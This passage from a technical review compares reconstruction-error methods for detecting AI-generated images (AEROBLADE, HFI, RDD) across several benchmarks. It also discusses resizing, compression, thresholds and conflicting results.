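The ten generated images with high errors show how the correction works. Their average error was 0.029 and their average HFI score was −0.011, so the blurred copies must have had an average error of 0.040 (0.029 − 0.040 = −0.011). Blurring removed detail from these images but made them harder to reconstruct, likely because it damaged the decoder's trace, so the copies no longer resembled something the decoder would produce.

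The ten plain photographs had an average error of 0.003. Errors cannot be negative, so the photographs' average HFI score is at most 0.003. For that score to be as low as −0.011, their blurred copies would need an average error of 0.014, more than four times that of the originals. That is unlikely for photographs with little detail to lose and no decoder trace to damage. HFI therefore corrects the order mainly by lowering the scores of generated images, while plain photographs should stay near zero. Choi and colleagues report that HFI separates most, but not all, of these extreme cases.

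The HFI paper explains its method by aliasing, the distortion that appears when a picture has detail too fine for the smaller grid it is reduced to. An encoder shrinks the image, so unfamiliar fine detail should come back distorted. The paper's own comparison of filters fits this explanation poorly. With the full LPIPS distance, AEROBLADE had a mean AP of 0.894 on the GenImage benchmark. HFI reached 0.966 with a 3 by 3 pixel Gaussian blur and 0.964 with a simple local average. Removing all detail above a fixed frequency did not beat AEROBLADE at any of the eight cutoffs tested, and the cutoff that aliasing theory recommends scored 0.887. The gain from a small local blur evidently comes from something other than the general removal of fine detail.

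### RDD: adding rotation and a second score

The later paper, presented at CVPR in 2026, extends this idea into a method called RDD (reconstruction debiasing detection). RDD changes an image in a way that keeps its misleading property but disturbs the trace of generation, then subtracts the changed copy's error. One such change is blurring, which gives the same formula as HFI. The other is a 90-degree rotation, which doesn't affect how simple the image is. Choi and colleagues found that rotation made generated images harder to reconstruct and affected real ones less.

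Writing R(x) for the rotated image, the combined image score is

S_image(x) = HFI(x) − λ · HFI(R(x)), with λ = 0.5

which requires four reconstructions: the original, its blurred copy, and the same two after rotation. If some part of the HFI score comes only from content, it should be about equal before and after rotation, so the subtraction halves it. In the test with blacked-out backgrounds, this score successfully separated the real photographs from the generated images. The exact angle matters little, since rotations of 45 and 180 degrees worked about as well on GenImage.

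Image reconstruction is less suited to detecting images from generators without a similar autoencoder, such as generative adversarial networks. RDD therefore adds a score from the diffusion model. RDD encodes the image into a latent array z, adds a little random noise, and has the diffusion model predict that noise. L(z) is the average prediction error over several noise samples. The diffusion model learned from real images, so L(z) should be low for real images and higher for images from unrelated generators, the reverse of AEROBLADE's score.

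L(z) has a bias of its own. Latent arrays with a larger norm, meaning a larger overall magnitude, tend to have lower errors whatever their source. Rotating the array moves its entries around without changing its norm, so Choi and colleagues subtract again:

S_latent(z) = L(R(z)) − L(z)

A real image should have a large value, because its latent array is familiar to the diffusion model and the rotated one is not. The final score multiplies the two parts:

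S_RDD(x) = S_image(x) · S_latent(E(x))²

Invented numbers show how the product behaves. A detailed photograph with an image score of 0.006 and a latent score of 0.5 has an RDD score of 0.0015. An image from an unrelated generator might have the same image score but a latent score of 0.1, giving a product of 0.00006. A Stable Diffusion image with an image score of −0.013 and a latent score of 0.5 has a product of about −0.003. Both generated images score below the photograph. But a very plain photograph, with an image score close to zero, would also have a product close to zero, so the multiplication cannot separate it from generated images.

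### Results on GenImage

Both papers compare their methods with AEROBLADE on GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with images from eight generators. The HFI paper reports AP and the RDD paper reports AUROC, so the table has a separate AEROBLADE column for each.

| Generator | AEROBLADE, AP | HFI, AP | AEROBLADE, AUROC | RDD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.838 | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.926 |
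| BigGAN | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.997 |
| GLIDE | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Midjourney | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| VQDM | 0.723 | 0.905 | 0.721 | 0.946 |
| Wukong | 0.984 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Mean | 0.935 | 0.977 | 0.932 | 0.981 |

More than three quarters of each method's average gain comes from ADM, which has no autoencoder, and VQDM, whose autoencoder was not in the set. AEROBLADE already scored near the maximum on the Stable Diffusion models. Most of RDD's gain comes from the image score, which reached 0.969 alone, compared with 0.667 for the latent score. The latent score contributes more on other kinds of generators.

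Each new method's developers ran these comparisons themselves. They do not seem to have put AEROBLADE at a disadvantage, since its AUROC of 0.932 is well above the 0.825 that Zhou and Wang measured with a single autoencoder on a sample of GenImage. The RDD paper does not compare RDD with HFI, so we cannot tell from the table which of the two is better.

The benchmark is a larger concern. GenImage has the file-format bias described earlier, and neither paper describes saving all the images in the same format. This could favour HFI and RDD in particular, because both depend on fine detail, where JPEG compression adds artifacts. The generated images also come in only a few sizes, as Pandey notes. In the HFI tests, Choi and colleagues enlarged images too small for the autoencoder, which could have made some generators' images smoother than the photographs.

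Both corrections also take more computation. HFI doubles the number of reconstructions, while RDD quadruples it and runs the diffusion model as well. The RDD paper lists the slower speed as a limitation.

Pandey dealt with a related problem in a classifier he trained to tell real photographs from copies that had passed through an autoencoder. The copies are slightly smoother, so such a classifier can learn that smooth pictures are generated. To prevent this, he added blurred photographs to the training data, labelled as real, with just enough blur to match the copies' loss of detail. Without them, the false-alarm rate on blurred real photographs rose to between 13% and 40%, at thresholds meant to flag 5% of real images. The HFI and RDD papers give no such rate for plain or blurred photographs, so it is unknown how many of them the corrected scores would still flag.

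## Later tests on other generators, image processing and thresholds

HFI and RDD both correct the reconstruction error for image content, but they still need a suitable autoencoder to compute it. Many generators use one that isn't public, and some don't use an autoencoder at all.

### Generators without a matching autoencoder

Synthbuster is a benchmark with 1,000 images from each of nine generators. Each image was generated from a prompt describing one photograph in RAISE-1k, a collection of losslessly stored camera pictures. For the HFI paper, Choi and colleagues ran AEROBLADE on Synthbuster with the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2, Kandinsky 2.1 and MiniSD, a variant of Stable Diffusion for 256-pixel images. The table gives the AP.

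| Generator | Its own autoencoder | AEROBLADE | HFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | not public | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | in the set | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | in the set | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| GLIDE | none | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | in the set | 0.959 | 0.996 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | not in the set | 0.755 | 0.796 |
| Adobe Firefly | not public | 0.584 | 0.581 |
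| DALL-E 3 | not in the set | 0.579 | 0.648 |
| DALL-E 2 | none | 0.418 | 0.425 |

AEROBLADE did well on the Stable Diffusion versions whose autoencoders it had, and on Midjourney, whose decoder seems to be close to Stable Diffusion 2's. It did little better than chance on Firefly and DALL-E 3. DALL-E 3 uses the same latent space as Stable Diffusion but has its own decoder for turning latents into pixels, so AEROBLADE needs a similar decoder as well as a shared encoder. HFI's correction hardly improved detection on these generators.

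GLIDE is the exception, because AEROBLADE detected its images even though it has no autoencoder. Its images are only 256 pixels wide, and Choi and colleagues enlarged small images to 512, which makes them smoother and easier to reconstruct. Enlargement can't be the whole reason, because Zhou and Wang got an AUROC of 0.922 on GLIDE images from another benchmark without resizing them, compared with 0.983 after resizing.

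AEROBLADE does worse on LSUN-Bedroom, which compares 10,000 real photographs of bedrooms with images from five generative adversarial networks and five diffusion models. In the RDD paper, Choi and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.476 for AEROBLADE. Its AUROC was between 0.288 and 0.418 on the five adversarial networks, which means their images tended to have higher reconstruction errors than the photographs. Reversing the score would help with these generators but would misclassify Stable Diffusion's images. AEROBLADE reached only 0.601 on the one latent diffusion model, because that model's autoencoder was not among those it used.

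RDD had a mean of 0.940 on the same images because of its second score, which comes from the diffusion model. That score alone reached 0.963, while the corrected reconstruction error alone reached 0.464. Ricker and colleagues designed AEROBLADE for latent diffusion models, so most of this benchmark is outside its intended scope. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* calls this restriction the method's main limitation.

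### Weak results with the right autoencoder

DiffusionFace is a benchmark of faces generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, some from text prompts and others by altering a real photograph. A missing autoencoder does not explain AEROBLADE's results on it. The table shows AEROBLADE's AP in the HFI paper using each of three autoencoders alone and using the minimum reconstruction error over all four.

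| Faces | Stable Diffusion 1 autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder | Kandinsky 2.1 autoencoder | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.5, from a photograph | 0.982 | 0.861 | 0.666 | 0.964 |
| Version 1.5, from text | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.813 |
| Version 2.1, from a photograph | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| Version 2.1, from text | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.453 | 0.459 |

AEROBLADE's AP on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 0.994 in the original tests, compared with 0.459 here. Choi and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the results for the single autoencoders may help explain it. In the first row, the matching autoencoder is clearly the best, as it should be if the images carry its decoder's trace. In the other three rows, all the autoencoders do about equally well or badly, which suggests that the trace is missing, possibly because somebody resized or compressed these images after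 generating them. Without the trace, the score would mostly reflect how simple the faces are compared with the real portraits.

### Whether published autoencoders would solve the problem

Ricker and colleagues suggest adding any missing autoencoders to the set. They also propose that companies publish their autoencoders, which would extend this to closed models. Covering more generators this way is difficult because the autoencoder must match exactly. On another benchmark, Pandey found that, at a false positive rate of 5%, AEROBLADE detected 90% of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with the original decoder and 33% with its fine-tuned copy.

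A mismatch can easily occur. The Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder has two releases, and Pandey's DINOv3 score detects the model's images with only one of them. Pandey first chose the wrong one and found the other in the model's official repository only after his test failed. No weight differs by more than 0.042 between the two decoders. A company that followed the proposal would therefore have to publish every version it had used, and users would need to include them all in their tests.

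DALL-E 3 offers a test of the proposal, because OpenAI released a decoder for the model. Pandey's score detected 34.5% of DALL-E 3 images with this decoder, barely more than the 32.5% it detected with either Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder or one from the FLUX family. He can't confirm that the service used the released version. The decoder also adds random noise, so it might fail to reproduce even its own images. If this explains the low detection rate, publishing decoders would help only with those that give the same output each time.

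Pandey tested eight autoencoders, including two newer ones, the FLUX-family autoencoder and DC-AE. Neither of the newer two detected more than 8% of Firefly's images, and the best of the eight detected 8.5%. None of the generators Pandey tested is known to use either of the newer two, so the results do not show how well these autoencoders would detect images from generators that do use them.

Using more autoencoders also takes longer. On Pandey's laptop, AEROBLADE took 699 milliseconds per image with three autoencoders, while a trained detector that runs DINOv3 once per image took 58 milliseconds.

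### Resizing, compression and blur

Small choices in preparing the images can change the result even when the set of autoencoders is fixed. In their audit, published in June 2026, Zhou and Wang either resized each image so that its shorter side had 512 pixels or cropped it at its original resolution. For individual generators, resizing could affect the result more than the choice of LPIPS network.

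| Generator | Original resolution | Resized to 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.528 | 0.911 |
| Midjourney | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| ADM | 0.697 | 0.772 |
| VQDM | 0.664 | 0.649 |

These AUROC values are for VGG16. BigGAN's images are 128 pixels wide, so resizing enlarges them fourfold and makes them very smooth. Midjourney's are 1,024 pixels wide, so resizing shrinks them by half and disturbs the pixel pattern that the decoder produced. The ranking of generators by difficulty therefore depends on resizing, which takes BigGAN's images from nearly undetectable to easy to detect and makes Midjourney's harder to detect.

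Zhou and Wang also tested whether the different file formats in their data had distorted the results. Saving every image as a JPEG at quality 95 barely changed the overall AUROC, but it changed the apparent robustness to further compression more. With the original files and AlexNet, heavy compression seemed to improve detection, with AUROC rising from 0.740 to 0.762. They attribute this to the photographs already being JPEGs, so further compression initially affected them less than it affected the generated images.

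Once all files started in the same format, compression raised the AUROC only from 0.749 to 0.760, half the earlier improvement, and almost all of that gain came from BigGAN. With VGG16, the same compression lowered the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.775. AEROBLADE uses VGG16, so this second result is a better guide to how compression affects it.

Blur makes real photographs easier to reconstruct, so AEROBLADE mistakes more of them for generated images. Pandey set AEROBLADE's threshold to flag 5% of the real photographs in GenImage. When he slightly blurred the test photographs, it flagged 48% of them. The original blur tests could not show this because they measured only AP.

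Images collected from the web combine several of these difficulties. On Chameleon, a benchmark of such images, AEROBLADE detected 5.2% of the generated ones at a false positive rate of 5%, about what random guessing would achieve. Some probably come from generators outside the set, but processing also makes them harder to detect. Pandey's own detector, trained to compare an image with its reconstruction, found 75% of the generated Chameleon images whose dimensions looked like untouched generator output, and 42% of those that had almost certainly been resized, judging by their dimensions.

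These tests all involve ordinary image processing, but in August 2026 Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer found that deliberate, barely visible changes to an image defeat this family of detectors.

### Why a good ranking can still make a poor detector

AP and AUROC measure whether generated images rank below photographs within one test set. A working detector also needs a threshold, and the right value can differ between sets.

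Suppose, with invented numbers, that one collection contains street scenes, with errors of 0.004 to 0.008 for generated images and 0.012 to 0.030 for photographs. A threshold of 0.010 separates them perfectly. A second collection contains products on plain backgrounds, with errors of 0.001 to 0.003 for generated images and 0.005 to 0.009 for photographs. The AUROC is 1 in both collections, but the threshold from the first would flag every photograph in the second as generated. The balanced accuracy on the second collection, which is the average of the accuracies on real and generated images, would be 50%.

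Zhou and Wang state that they did not study whether thresholds carry over. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, October 2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to FLUX.2 and GPT Image-2. For each generator, it used 100 real images and 100 generated from matching prompts. AEROBLADE's balanced accuracy was exactly 50.0% on all ten, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose autoencoder is in AEROBLADE's default set.

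The cause is the threshold. Hashmi and colleagues used what they call each detector's native threshold, which was 0.5 for detectors that output a probability and 0 for those that output a logit, an unbounded score whose sign gives the decision. AEROBLADE outputs neither, and its released code has no threshold. Its distances are far below 0.5, and the code saves them as negative numbers, so either threshold puts practically every image in the same class. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that this happened.

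The 50.0% figure therefore shows how AEROBLADE performs without calibration, not how well it ranks images from newer generators. Even with a proper threshold, the results might have been poor, because Hashmi and colleagues resized all the images to 512 pixels, which can damage the trace left by the decoder.

The results of their own detector also depend heavily on calibration. It reconstructs an image with a full generator and certifies the image as real if the reconstruction is poor enough. For each generator, they choose a threshold that wrongly certifies at most 1% of that generator's images. Of 3,000 images from Reddit, the detector certified 1,116 with the threshold for a 2022 generator, but only between 55 and 79 with the thresholds for 2024 generators.

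Hashmi and colleagues take the drop as evidence that newer generators can reproduce more of the images found online. According to their appendix, however, they reconstructed the Reddit images only once, with Stable Diffusion 3, and applied all the thresholds to those same reconstructions, so the counts differ only because the thresholds differ.

A practical way to set AEROBLADE's threshold is to collect photographs from the intended source, compute their reconstruction errors and choose the value below which 5% of those errors fall. This requires no generated images, but the false alarm rate will stay near 5% only while new photographs resemble those in the sample. The detector may also still miss many generated images.

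### Two conflicting results on Synthbuster

When Pandey calibrated AEROBLADE in this way on Synthbuster, it detected 10.8% of all generated images at a false positive rate of 5%, and between 7.0% and 8.5% of those from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4 and 2. This seems incompatible with the HFI paper, in which Choi and colleagues reported an AP of about 0.96 for the same three versions. Both studies included the matching autoencoders.

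The two measures differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose that a detector catches 8.5% of generated images at a false positive rate of 5%. To reach any recall r above 0.085, it must then accept a false positive rate of at least 0.05. With equally large classes, its precision at that point is at most r / (r + 0.05). Even if its precision were perfect up to a recall of 0.085, its AP could not exceed

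0.085 + ∫ r / (r + 0.05) dr ≈ 0.90, with the integral running from 0.085 to 1.

An AP of 0.96 is therefore impossible if both studies used the same scores and photographs. However, Pandey set a single threshold on photographs matched to all nine generators, so the false positive rate for the photographs matched to any one generator could be below 5%, which would loosen the bound.

The two procedures differ in several other ways:

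| | HFI paper | Pandey |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image scored | up to 512 by 512 pixels | up to 256 by 256 pixels |
| Autoencoders | four | three |
| JPEG compression before scoring | none described | quality 95, also tested without |
| Real photographs | no size matching described | shrunk to the size of the matching generated image |

Compression is not the cause, since the 10.8% comes from the original files and compression lowered it only to 8.9%. The smaller crop and set of autoencoders are also unlikely to be the main cause, because AEROBLADE detected 90% of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images on GenImage with the same crop and only that model's own autoencoder.

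The most likely explanation is the photographs. RAISE pictures are about 4,300 to 4,900 pixels wide, so a 512-pixel crop covers roughly a tenth of the width and keeps the camera's fine noise. Autoencoders reproduce random noise poorly, which raises the photograph's error. Shrinking the whole picture before reconstruction averages away much of the noise. Plain areas such as sky then become very easy to reconstruct, so the threshold has to be lower to avoid flagging photographs as generated.

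Pandey's own score gives some support for this. With Kandinsky's autoencoder, which has no connection to Stable Diffusion 1.3, it detected 9% of Stable Diffusion 1.3 images when he compared them with shrunken photographs, and 68% when he compared the same images with crops at the original resolution. But the effect depends on the autoencoder. With the FLUX-family autoencoder, detection fell from 19.5% against shrunken photographs to zero against crops. Pandey reports AEROBLADE's results only for shrunken photographs, and running it on the crops would test this directly.

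If this explanation is right, much of the 0.96 reflects the difference between full-size camera files and generated images. Photographs online are usually smaller than the camera originals, so the lower figure may be closer to the method's performance in ordinary use.

### Combining AEROBLADE with a trained detector

A weak detector can still be useful if it catches images that another misses. Pandey combined AEROBLADE with SimLBR, a classifier trained on DINOv3 features of 162,000 real and 162,000 generated images. He used only real photographs to put the two scores on a common scale, then added them. The table shows the share of generated images detected at a 5% false positive rate, and the share of slightly blurred photographs flagged at the same threshold.

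| Benchmark | Detected, SimLBR alone | Detected, with AEROBLADE | Blurred photographs flagged, SimLBR alone | Blurred photographs flagged, with AEROBLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 83.5% | 87.2% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Chameleon | 84.5% | 85.5% | 7.5% | 18.0% |
| Synthbuster | 81.9% | 81.9% | 4.8% | 13.2% |

Adding AEROBLADE to SimLBR gained a few points on GenImage and nothing on Synthbuster, while false alarms on blurred photographs more than doubled on every benchmark. SimLBR worked better with Pandey's own trained detector, which also compares an image with its reconstruction. Together they detected 92.1% of the generated images in Synthbuster and flagged only 3.0% of the blurred photographs. Pandey's detector had learned from blurred photographs in its training data not to treat smoothness as a sign of generation.

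Zhou and Wang also failed to improve detection by averaging reconstruction error with another training-free score, which measures how much an image's features change after adding a little noise. The average reached an AUROC of 0.829, slightly below the 0.835 of reconstruction error alone. They combined the scores because the two fail on different generators, but the noise score rates Stable Diffusion's images as more likely to be real than the photographs.
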